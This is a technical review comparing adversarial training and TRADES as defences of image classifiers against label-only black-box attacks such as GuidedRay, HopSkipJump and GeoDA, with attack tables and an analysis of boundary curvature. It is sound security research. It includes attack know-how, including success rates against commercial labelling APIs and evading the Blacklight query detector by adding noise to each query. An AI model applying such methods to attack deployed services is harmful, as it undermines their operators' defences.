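Targeted attacks lose much more of their success against adversarial training. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, one adversarially trained and one undefended. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, they chose a wrong class at random and gave each attack one picture of that class. Their own attack, GuidedRay, makes altered copies of this picture to find a promising pattern of signs, then improves the pattern with RayS's search. The table gives success rates at ε = 0.03.

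| Attack | Undefended, 1,000 queries | Undefended, 5,000 queries | Adversarially trained, 1,000 queries | Adversarially trained, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On a TRADES network, GuidedRay also reached 5.7% at 5,000 queries.

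Extra queries helped the older attacks greatly on the undefended network but hardly at all on the adversarially trained one. GuidedRay's success rate on the adversarially trained network still rose from 4.8% at 3,000 queries to 5.7% at 5,000, and would probably have risen further with a larger budget.

A targeted success rate of 5.7% is compatible with a much higher untargeted success rate, so the network may not be robust on the other 94.3% of images. Each image has nine possible wrong classes, and the attack tried only one. If the attack could reach all nine classes from each vulnerable image, trying every class would still break only about 5.7% of images. If it could reach only one class from each, trying all nine would break about 9 × 5.7%, or 51%.

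### Attacks that minimise ℓ2 distortion

Xu and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on two defended ImageNet models, one with adversarial training and one with MIMIR. They plotted mean distortion and success rate against the number of queries and found that their own attacks, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, performed best overall. PARS-OPT used a surrogate model, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

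These results are more useful for ranking attacks than for judging how well the defences work, because the ℓ2 success threshold allows perturbations well outside the usual ImageNet training radius.

### Is adversarial training enough against a realistic attacker?

Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can be a highly effective baseline defence for models that people query through an API. The best argument for this is how easily attacks succeed on some real services. When Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services with ε = 0.05, the self-adjusting DPAttack succeeded on 75% of images for Tencent, 90% for Baidu and 100% for Google and Imagga, with an average of about 20 queries per success. The companies' training methods are unknown, but these rates are much closer to those for undefended networks than for adversarially trained ones. A defence that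 still stopped half of the attacks after 1,000 queries would be a large improvement, although it would probably also reduce accuracy on unmodified images.

The improvement is less likely to be enough if the attacker can use any of several images instead of having to get one particular image past the model. At ε = 0.03, DPAttack succeeded on 28% of images for the defended ImageNet network. An attacker who tried five images chosen at random would have an 81% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.72⁵), using at most 5,000 queries in total.

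Real attackers can also exceed the training radius, as long as the change escapes notice or leaves the image usable. If nobody inspects the images, a change of 0.10 may be acceptable, and DPAttack succeeded on 87% of images at that limit against the same network.

Most of these attacks send many similar images, so a defender can try to detect them by monitoring queries. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, which looks for overlapping queries, in front of an undefended vision transformer. It detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after an average of nine, five and two queries respectively. It also detected the ordinary version of DPAttack in more than three-quarters of cases. But when they added random noise to each query, DPAttack escaped detection entirely and still succeeded on up to 43% of images within 100 queries, compared with 48% without the detector.

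The main objection to relying on adversarial training is that attacks keep improving while a deployed model stays the same. Attacks have improved unevenly so far. On the defended ImageNet network, success at 1,000 queries rose only from 44.5% with RayS (2020) to 50.5% with DPAttack (2026). Targeted attacks have improved more. GuidedRay succeeded on 57 of 1,000 images against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, while none of the older attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested succeeded on more than 13.

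New defences can also help attackers, who can use published robust models as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust surrogates, its success rate on the defended Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The same change made BASES much less effective on an undefended ResNet-50, so attackers must choose their surrogates carefully.

White-box results show how much label-only attacks could still improve. On the defended ResNet-50, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 43.8% of the attacked images, while SignFlip found them for 4.3%. To close that gap, a label-only attack would only need a more efficient way to find adversarial examples that are known to exist. Anyone deploying a model for several years should therefore plan around the white-box figure.

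## Whether TRADES holds up better than adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, the public TRADES network is harder to fool at the usual ε than the original adversarially trained one. This does not show that TRADES is the better method, because the two networks differ in more than their loss. Several studies include attacks on both defences, but they vary in how well they isolate the effect of the loss.

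### The 2018 contest

TRADES became known through a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The contest had one track for defences, one for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks, and the entries competed against each other (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*). The defence track had 352 participants.

The models classified photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into 200 classes. An attack could make up to 1,000 queries per photograph, and each query returned only the predicted label. A model had to return the same label every time it received the same image, and it could not store earlier queries. These rules excluded randomised defences and query monitoring.

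The organisers scored each defence with the five best untargeted attacks:

model score = median over images of [ min over the five attacks of ‖x′ − x‖₂ ]

If the smallest changes that any of the five attacks found for five images have lengths of 0.8, 1.5, 2.1, 3.0 and 6.4, the model's score is the median, 2.1. Taking the minimum over several attacks is sensible, because a defence gains nothing by stopping only some of them. The final round used 500 secret images, although the organisers eliminated half of the entries after testing them on only ten.

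The attacks used only labels from the target, but they relied heavily on surrogate models:

- The winning untargeted attack computed promising directions on 11 surrogates, searched along each for the target's decision boundary, and refined the best result with the Boundary Attack.
- The runner-up started from an image that fooled a surrogate. It then made random changes described by only 300 numbers, which it stretched over the middle of the picture.
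- The third-placed attack came from the TRADES team itself and used a TRADES network as its surrogate. If that surrogate resembled the team's own defence, the contest was slightly harder on TRADES than on its rivals.

TRADES still won, and Zhang and colleagues report that fooling their entry took image changes 11.41% larger than fooling the runner-up. They call this a difference in mean distance, although the official score was a median.

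The next two defences both used forms of adversarial training, so the contest looks like a direct comparison. But the entries had little else in common:

| Place | Training | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRADES | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 combined |
| 2 | PGD adversarial training, plus images made with other networks | two ResNet-18s and an Inception-v4 combined |
| 3 | adversarial training on the closest adversarial example found | one ResNeXt-50, already trained on ImageNet |

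The winners gave half the total weight to a 152-layer network. They also expanded the 100,000 training images to 550,000 by adding altered copies. The runner-up trained with an ε of 4 brightness levels and the third team with an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, while the winners' description of their entry gives no ε, β or accuracy on unchanged images. Any of these differences could account for an 11% lead.

The winners' robustness also may not have extended far beyond the contest. When Brendel and colleagues attacked the top three defences with white-box methods, little of their improvement over the baseline models remained. Much of what the contest rewarded was therefore resistance to attacks with 1,000 queries.

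### The same architecture and the same ε

The two CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues are much more closely matched. Both are public Wide ResNet-34-10 networks, and the benchmark lists a training ε of 8/255 for both. But on unchanged images, the adversarially trained model is 87.3% accurate and the TRADES model is 84.9% accurate.

The table gives accuracy under several untargeted ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255, ordered from the strongest attack to no attack. BIM is a multi-step gradient attack very similar to PGD. NATTACK, SPSA and NES use the model's scores and could make up to 20,000 queries per image.

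| Attack | Access | Adversarial training | TRADES | TRADES lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | white-box | 48.3% | 56.8% | 8.5 |
| NATTACK | scores | 48.6% | 55.8% | 7.2 |
| FGSM | white-box | 56.0% | 60.9% | 4.9 |
| SPSA | scores | 61.1% | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| NES | scores | 65.5% | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| none | – | 87.3% | 84.9% | −2.4 |

TRADES's lead shrinks steadily as the attacks get weaker, partly because TRADES misclassifies more images without any attack. Attack success rates remove this effect because they count only correctly classified images. BIM succeeds on about 45% of these images for adversarial training and 33% for TRADES, while NES succeeds on 25% and 21%. TRADES is still ahead on this measure, but its lead falls from 12 points under BIM to 4 under NES.

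Decision-based attacks often find even fewer adversarial examples than NES did, so reporting accuracy over the whole test set could easily reverse the ranking.

The ranking also depends on ε. Under white-box attack, TRADES is more accurate than adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Because 0.15 is nearly five times the training radius of 8/255, the reversal matters little to anyone who only wants protection within that radius. It matters more to an evaluator who reports a single success rate at one large ε, which is why Dong and colleagues recommend reporting whole curves across ε.

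Dong and colleagues ran their label-only tests with the Boundary Attack and the Evolutionary Attack, a similar random search that learns which directions have worked. Both attacks measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, so the two ℓ∞-trained networks faced a kind of perturbation they were not trained on. Plots of accuracy against both distance and queries showed that the defences behaved much as they had under score-based attacks. The clearest result was the strength of a randomised defence, not a difference between the two baselines. The benchmark has no TRADES model for ImageNet, so it compares the two methods only on CIFAR-10.

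### When ordinary accuracy explains the lead

A comparison in the TRADES paper shows that accuracy under attack can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copy of the adversarially trained network, with the same architecture as their TRADES network, and ran transfer attacks against both at ε = 0.031. The TRADES network, which used β = 1, classified 88.64% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 85.49% for the copy.

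| Source of the attack images | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, TRADES | Success rate, adversarial training | Success rate, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 84.39% | 87.60% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| The other defended network | 66.00% | 70.14% | 22.8% | 20.9% |

The success rates are calculated from the accuracies. In the first row, TRADES is 3.2 points more accurate after the attack, but it was already 3.15 points ahead before it. The attack fooled almost the same share of correctly classified images on both networks, so nearly all of TRADES's lead comes from its higher accuracy on unattacked images.

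The second row shows a gap of about 2 points in success rate, but each network was attacked with images made using the other, so the two did not face the same attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRADES networks produce stronger attack images, which would put adversarial training at a disadvantage here. The transfer tests by Dong and colleagues have the same problem, since they also used TRADES and adversarial training as surrogates against each other.

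### RayS and inflated claims of robustness

Comparisons that rely on PGD can also be wrong when PGD overestimates a defence's robustness. Chen and Gu used RayS to check for this in several defences that claimed the best robust accuracy at the time. For some of them, robust accuracy was much lower under RayS than under PGD, by up to 28 percentage points.

Such a defence could therefore have ranked well above both baselines in a table of PGD results even if it was less robust than either.

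TRADES's own lead does not seem to be an illusion of this kind. On the public CIFAR-10 networks, TRADES leads by 9.6 points under PGD and by 9.0 points under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the lead had come from PGD working poorly against TRADES, most of it should have disappeared under AutoAttack.

RayS is better at exposing a bad defence than at ranking two good ones. Chen and Gu prove that a simple version of the attack, which flips one sign of the perturbation at a time, eventually reaches a pattern of signs that no single flip can improve. Flipping several signs together might still find a much closer point on the decision boundary. If RayS stops at such patterns more often on one network than on the other, that network will look more robust than it is.

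GuidedRay had the same success rate, 5.7%, on its adversarially trained and TRADES networks, but with about 1,000 images per network, chance could produce this tie even if the true rates differed by roughly 2 points. Because both rates are so low, the tie is weak evidence of how the networks compare under a stronger attack.

### Surrogates that suit one defence better

Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT against two kinds of defence, adversarial training and TRADES. They ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images and budgets of up to 10,000 queries.

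On ImageNet, the targets and surrogates were all ResNet-50s. The surrogates were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 or 8/255, or an ℓ2 radius of 3. Prior-OPT performed best when it used two of these surrogates.

The study presents its results on defended models as curves of distortion and success rate, and its conclusions concern only the attacks. It does not match the defences by accuracy on unchanged images. Its detailed distortion tables cover undefended models.

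Even with matched networks, this design would be a poor test of which defence is stronger, because every surrogate for the defended models was trained with adversarial training and none with TRADES. A surrogate's gradient is probably more useful against a target with the same kind of training. Suppose the surrogate gradient's cosine with the true gradient is 0.3 for an adversarially trained ImageNet target and 0.2 for a TRADES one. Prior-OPT's estimate would then have a typical cosine of about 0.30 on the first and 0.20 on the second, and TRADES would seem more robust simply because the attacker used a surrogate trained with the other defence.

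Results on the undefended CLIP model suggest how large such an effect could be. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's mean distortion was 18.2 with a ResNet-50 surrogate and about a fifth lower, 14.4, with ConViT. With five surrogates it fell to 5.7, while Sign-OPT, which uses none, was at 35.7. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the median change that BIM needed was also about a fifth smaller for adversarial training (0.030) than for TRADES (0.037).

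An evaluator who wants to compare the two defences should therefore either use no surrogates or give each target one surrogate of each kind.

### The loss or the training details

The best evidence that the TRADES loss itself helps comes from Zhang and colleagues' white-box tests. They trained several Wide ResNet-34-10 networks and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. The mixed loss in the table adds the cross-entropy on attacked images to the cross-entropy on unchanged ones. The network trained with it used the same batch size, learning rate and number of PGD steps as the TRADES network.

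| Training loss | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, their own copy | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| Mixed loss | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Ordinary accuracy is nearly equal here, but TRADES is 9 to 11 points more robust. The mixed loss is an especially useful comparison because, like TRADES, it trains on both the original and attacked versions of each image. The main difference is that TRADES compares the prediction on the attacked image with the prediction on the original, while the mixed loss compares it with the correct label.

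However, a shared training schedule is fair only if it suits every loss. In the robust-overfitting experiment by Rice and colleagues, adversarial training peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy, almost exactly the table's figure for TRADES, and ended at 48.6%, close to the table's figure for adversarial training. The networks and attacks were not identical, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that Zhang and colleagues may have compared a TRADES network trained for about the right length of time with an adversarially trained one whose robust accuracy had already fallen from its peak.

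The early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues matches the TRADES checkpoint under AutoAttack too. The early-stopped network is twice as wide, but width probably explains little of its 9-point lead over the original adversarially trained network. When Mądry and colleagues made their network ten times wider, they gained only about 2 points.

With other training recipes, either method can be more robust. In the robust self-training experiments, TRADES was 4.6 points more robust than adversarial training but 2.1 points less accurate on unchanged images. Adversarial training was 1.5 points more robust on the small transformer with MIMIR's pre-training. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, with 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for adversarial training.

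This evidence does not support a general ranking. Of the two usual CIFAR-10 checkpoints, the TRADES one is more robust to a strong attack at the ε used in training. Most of that difference probably comes from training length and other details of the recipe, because adversarial training with early stopping matches TRADES. The TRADES loss may still contribute, perhaps by making the stopping point less critical, but no label-only study has isolated its effect.

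TRADES does have a practical advantage in β. Raising it from 1 to 6 gained about 2 points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy lost. The nearest equivalent in adversarial training is raising the training ε, and when Gowal and colleagues tried that, they gained slightly less robust accuracy than they lost in ordinary accuracy. The networks and attacks differed and the change in ε was small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but β appears to be the more effective control.

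For a fairer test, a researcher could train both defences with early stopping and several random seeds, adjust β in TRADES until the two defences had the same accuracy on unchanged images, and run the same label-only attacks on every network. Any remaining difference in distortion or success rate would be much better evidence about the effect of the loss than a difference between the public checkpoints.

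## Measuring the robustness gained when queries are few

Against label-only attacks, the robustness that either defence adds to an undefended network depends heavily on the number of queries. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) measure the protection by the robustness gain, here the ℓ2 distortion needed on the adversarially trained network divided by that needed on the undefended one. They found a gain of about 17 for a white-box attack and smaller gains for label-only attacks, and concluded that adversarial training protects less well against the kind of attacker that a real service is likely to face.

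### The experiment

Rahmati and colleagues used two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one undefended and one adversarially trained. They ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA on 300 random images that both networks classify correctly. For the white-box comparison, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 images. DeepFool approximates the network's scores as linear, moves the image to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes.

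| DeepFool result | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distortion | 0.209 | 3.618 |
| Median number of iterations | 4 | 2 |
| Largest number of iterations | 15 | 4 |

The gain was 3.618/0.209, or about 17.3. For the label-only attacks, the gain was lower and rose with the number of queries. HopSkipJump and GeoDA reached almost the same distortion on the undefended network, but GeoDA needed much less distortion on the defended one.

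At any query budget, the attacks still needed larger changes to the image to fool the defended network. The "double-edged sword" of the title therefore refers to a smaller benefit than white-box tests suggest. The label-only results show no evidence that adversarial training made the network easier to fool.

The figure of 17 is uncertain. *GeoDA*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, gives DeepFool's median distortion on an undefended ResNet-50 as 0.026, an eighth of the figure in the later paper. Different test images are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two papers may have scaled or summarised the distortions differently. Dividing by 0.026 instead would give a gain of nearly 140.

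### Why a flatter boundary might help the attacker

Rahmati and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the shape of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump and GeoDA estimate the boundary's normal at one point and use it to find a point closer to the original image. A flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so an estimate made far from the closest point is still useful there, but it is less useful on a curved boundary because the normal changes between the two points.

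Suppose a cross-section of the boundary is an arc of a circle with radius 100, and the attack has reached a point 20 units along the arc from the point closest to the image. The normals at the two points differ by 20/100 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. With a radius of 400, they differ by about 3 degrees. If adversarial training flattens the boundary in this way, it moves the boundary further from the image but also makes the closest point easier to find.

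Rahmati and colleagues base their claim that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary partly on *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues. These researchers took ResNet-18 networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained them for 10 or 20 more epochs on images made with DeepFool. Plotted cross-sections of the boundary looked flatter afterwards.

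Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary, by calculating how quickly the gradient of the loss changes around 100 test images. The curvature was much lower after the extra training, and simple attacks then worked almost as well as complex ones. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

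This is good evidence that a flatter loss makes an attacker's search easier, at least when the attacker has gradients. DeepFool's faster convergence on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 supports this too. But a network can have a flat boundary and a strongly curved loss. If its score depends on a single pixel value x as (x − 0.5)³, the boundary is the flat surface x = 0.5, yet DeepFool needs many steps to approach it because the score is not linear in x. Fewer DeepFool steps are therefore only indirect evidence of a flatter boundary.

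A flatter loss also tends to increase the distance that an attacker must cover. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. When the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest ℓ2 change that raises the loss by an amount c has length:

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

Here g is the length of the gradient and ν is the greatest curvature. With g = 1 and c = 1, a curvature of 4 gives a distance of 0.5. As the loss flattens and the curvature approaches zero, the distance doubles to 1.

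To test whether flattening causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks by penalising the curvature of the loss instead of using adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 36.3% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. The flattening that might help a label-only attacker is therefore probably also a large part of why adversarial training works.

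### What a ratio of distortions can hide

A low robustness gain may only mean that the attack has not yet found a small perturbation for either network. Suppose a label-only attack has reached a distortion of 20 on the undefended network and 30 on the defended one. The gain is 1.5, but both distortions are many times the DeepFool values of 0.209 and 3.618, respectively. If success requires a distortion of at most 3, the attack has failed on both networks.

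The starting point alone can push the gain towards 1. HopSkipJump starts from a heavily altered image, whose distance from the original depends little on the distance to the nearest part of the boundary. If the attack starts at a distance of 50 on both networks, the gain is 1 before the search begins and can rise only as the attack approaches each network's different minimum distance.

The *GeoDA* results show how large this effect could be. In the version that searches all pixel values, GeoDA's median distortion on an undefended ResNet-50 was 11.76 after 1,000 queries, 3.35 after 5,000 and 1.06 after 20,000. If the DeepFool distortions (0.21 undefended, 3.62 defended) are the minimum distances, and GeoDA exceeds the minimum by the same amount on both networks, then the excess after 1,000 queries is 11.76 − 0.21 = 11.55. The distortion on the defended network would be 3.62 + 11.55 = 15.17,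 a gain of 1.3 times. The gain would be 2.0 times after 5,000 queries and 4.2 times after 20,000. Rahmati and colleagues observed this pattern, which the calculation reproduces without involving curvature.

However, the assumption of equal excess would not hold for GeoDA if both boundaries were perfectly flat. GeoDA moves from the original image along its estimate of the normal, so it meets a flat boundary at distance r/γ, where r is the minimum distance and γ is the cosine between the estimated and true normals. With 1,000 random test directions on a 224 by 224 image, γ is typically about 0.065, so the attack ends at about 15 times the minimum distance. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, that is 3.2 on the undefended network and 56 on the defended one. The gain is again 17, and it would be 17 with any number of queries.

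A smaller gain for GeoDA therefore suggests that at least one of the boundaries is not flat over the distances involved. GeoDA uses about a third of a 1,000-query budget for its last estimate, which should give a distortion of about 5.6 on a flat boundary 0.209 away. Its actual median distortion on the undefended ResNet-50 was about twice that. This is consistent with curvature slowing the attack on undefended networks, although the 0.209 distance comes from a different set of images.

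The same calculation shows that a flat boundary helps an attacker little when queries are few. Even on a perfectly flat boundary, a cosine of 0.065 between the estimated and true normals means they are 86 degrees apart. *GeoDA*'s error bound separates the error due to curvature, which shrinks as the attack repeats its steps, from the error due to limited queries, which shrinks only if the attack makes more queries per step.

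### The gain on both baselines

Published results on CIFAR-10 also let us calculate the gain for TRADES. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Tangent Attack and compared it with HopSkipJump. Both defended networks in the paper are ResNet-50s. The table gives mean ℓ∞ distortions for untargeted HopSkipJump on these networks and on an undefended Wide ResNet-28-10. The last two columns give the distortion on each defended network divided by that on the undefended one.

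| Queries | Undefended | Adversarial training | TRADES | Gain, adversarial training | Gain, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.145 | 0.162 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The gain rises with the number of queries here too, so the pattern is not limited to ImageNet or the ℓ2 norm. The exact gain is uncertain because the undefended network has a different architecture. Against another undefended network, PyramidNet-272, the gain from adversarial training rises from 1.4 to 6.8.

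Small query budgets also understate the difference between the defences. HopSkipJump needed 7% more distortion on the TRADES network than on the adversarially trained one after 300 queries, and 20% more after 10,000. The latter is close to the roughly 23% difference between the median white-box distortions that Dong and colleagues measured on the public checkpoints.

The same results show a much larger gain when it is measured in queries rather than distortion. HopSkipJump reached a mean distortion of 0.090 after 300 queries on the undefended network, 5,000 on the adversarially trained one and 10,000 on the TRADES one. The attacker therefore needed about 17 times as many queries against adversarial training and 33 times as many against TRADES. The ratio of distortions at 300 queries is only about 2, so it is a poor guide to how many more queries this attacker needs against the defences.

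Adversarial training also lowered attack success rates substantially when queries were few. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack at 1,000 queries succeeded less than a quarter as often on the defended network as on the undefended one.

### Whether GeoDA's lead comes from flatness

GeoDA's much better result than HopSkipJump on the defended network is the most direct support for the flatness explanation, because GeoDA assumes a nearly flat boundary. But GeoDA also has a version that searches only low frequencies, meaning smooth changes across the image. Rahmati and colleagues do not state which version they used. On an undefended ResNet-50, *GeoDA* reports these median ℓ2 distortions:

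| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA, all frequencies | GeoDA, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 |
| 5,000 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 |
| 20,000 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

At 1,000 queries, GeoDA's distortion was 19% lower than HopSkipJump's when GeoDA searched all frequencies and 44% lower when it searched only low ones. The two attacks performed almost equally on the undefended network in the later study, so Rahmati and colleagues more likely used the version that searches all frequencies. This supports their explanation only weakly, because differences in settings could also have made the attacks perform similarly.

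Results from Xu and colleagues show that either feature could produce a large lead by itself. They tested GeoDA without a reduced search space and QEBA, which runs HopSkipJump in a reduced space. On the undefended Inception-v4, the mean distortion after 2,000 queries was 44.5 for HopSkipJump, 20.1 for GeoDA and 16.5 for QEBA. On the Swin Transformer, QEBA's distortion was 31.1, again lower than GeoDA's. On both networks, reducing HopSkipJump's search space therefore lowered the distortion more than switching to GeoDA did.

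A low-frequency search might also help more against an adversarially trained network than against an undefended one. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's sensitivity and the frequencies of ordinary images. In the brightness channel, this correlation was strong for an adversarially trained network but almost absent for an undefended ResNet-50. If Rahmati and colleagues used the low-frequency version of GeoDA, this difference could explain its lead on the defended network, regardless of the boundary's shape.

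### The opposite claim from Tangent Attack

Ma and colleagues argue that adversarially trained and TRADES networks have more curved boundaries because robust overfitting increases the curvature significantly. They cite an earlier study for this and offer attack results as support, but do not measure the curvature themselves.

Tangent Attack uses an imaginary hemisphere to choose its next image, and the image it chooses is the best one if the decision boundary is flat. A generalised version stretches the hemisphere into half an ellipsoid so the attack can take fairly long steps near a curved boundary. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the generalised version did better than the original on both the adversarially trained network and the TRADES network.

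The generalised version also did better on two defences that compress the image before classifying it and, in most of the untargeted tests, on undefended networks. We can therefore infer little about adversarial training in particular from its advantage. On the adversarially trained and TRADES networks, it also performed only about as well as HopSkipJump, which does not adjust for curvature.

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained ResNet-50s. HopSkipJump did best in untargeted attacks, followed by the generalised Tangent Attack and then the original version. They suggest that these networks have extremely curved boundaries. But the attacks ranked in the same order on an undefended ResNet-101, with mean distortions of 4.019, 4.021 and 4.107 after 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks on the defended networks, both versions of Tangent Attack beat HopSkipJump.

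In both studies, researchers attacked adversarially trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, but they drew opposite conclusions about the decision boundary. In one study, an attack that assumes a flat boundary beat HopSkipJump, and the researchers inferred that the boundary was flat. In the other, a different attack with the same assumption lost to HopSkipJump, and the researchers inferred that the boundary was curved. The attacks differ in many other ways, so their ranking is a poor measure of curvature.

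### Measuring the curvature directly

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary. At a point on the boundary, their method calculates the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply the boundary bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. A flat boundary has zero curvature in every direction, and a sphere of radius 10 has a curvature of 1/10.

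Paiton and colleagues used spheres to check their formula against earlier ones. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the correct value is 0.1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis was wrong by about 150,000 on average, while the new formula was correct to within rounding error. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the older formulas may have worked in the cases they were designed for. The 2018 measurements of loss curvature did not use those older formulas.

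Paiton and colleagues mainly compared an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, using a training ε of 0.5. They replaced the usual activation functions with smooth ones because the usual functions produce a boundary made of flat pieces, with zero curvature on the pieces and undefined curvature at the creases where they meet. For each of 50 test images, they chose ten directions that reached the boundary in as short a distance as possible.

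Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of ordinary test images. A smaller check on a Wide ResNet-70-16 gave largely the same result. These results support the premise of Rahmati and colleagues much better than the ranking of attacks does.

Another measurement supports their explanation more directly. Paiton and colleagues found up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to the image, then measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between them. These distances were larger than those along the original directions, but by a smaller factor on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended one. A slight error in an attacker's direction would therefore increase the distance proportionally less on the adversarially trained network.

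The benefit to a label-only attacker may still be small. The two networks differed less in curvature in random subspaces than in subspaces chosen to contain nearby adversarial examples. A label-only attack begins with random directions because the attacker does not yet know which ones lead to a nearby boundary. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary more near the images than far from them, and these attacks usually start far away.

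Curvature also depends on scale. Suppose the boundary has a radius of curvature of 10 and lies 1 unit from the image. If training increases both lengths tenfold, the radius becomes 100 and the distance becomes 10. The curvature falls by a factor of ten, but the attacker faces the same shape at a larger size. The relevant quantity is the curvature κ multiplied by the distance r, which is 0.1 in both cases. *GeoDA*'s proof that the attack converges requires this product to be less than 1.

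Adversarial training therefore flattens the boundary in the relevant sense only if κ falls by a larger factor than r rises. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report at different ℓ2 distances suggest that the median distance rose from about 0.11 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10, a factor of seven or eight. DeepFool's figures imply a factor of 17 on ImageNet. Paiton and colleagues compare curvatures rather than the product κr, so their results do not settle whether the defended network is easier to search relative to the boundary's distance.

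Paiton and colleagues' findings are also compatible with the claim about robust overfitting, because an adversarially trained network's boundary can be flatter than an undefended network's and still become more curved if training continues too long. They did not compare early and late versions of the same network or test TRADES.

### An experiment that could decide

A first test that needs little computation would use a linear classifier, whose boundary has no curvature. An evaluator could place some images 0.2 from the boundary and others 3.6 from it, start HopSkipJump at the same distance from each image, and calculate the gain at each query budget. This would show how much of the pattern comes from distance and starting point alone.

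A fuller experiment on image classifiers would have four parts:

1. Train networks with the same architecture and smooth activation functions by ordinary training, adversarial training and TRADES, using several random seeds. For the two defences, keep both the early-stopped version and the final one.
2. For each image, estimate the minimum distance r with a strong white-box attack, and measure the boundary's curvature κ at the points that the label-only attacks visit.
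3. Start every attack at a boundary point about 10r from the image, and count the queries it needs to reach 2r.
4. Run HopSkipJump and GeoDA both with all frequencies and with the same set of low frequencies.

The third part compares the networks after accounting for their different distances. If flatness helps the attacker, the number of queries should fall as κr falls, including between the early and late versions of the same network. If the small gains come only from distance and the starting point, the attacker should need about the same number of queries for every network.

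The fourth part would explain why GeoDA leads on defended networks. If the lead disappears when both attacks search the same frequencies, the search space caused it. If the lead remains and grows as κr falls, Rahmati and colleagues are probably right that GeoDA exploits the flatter boundary.
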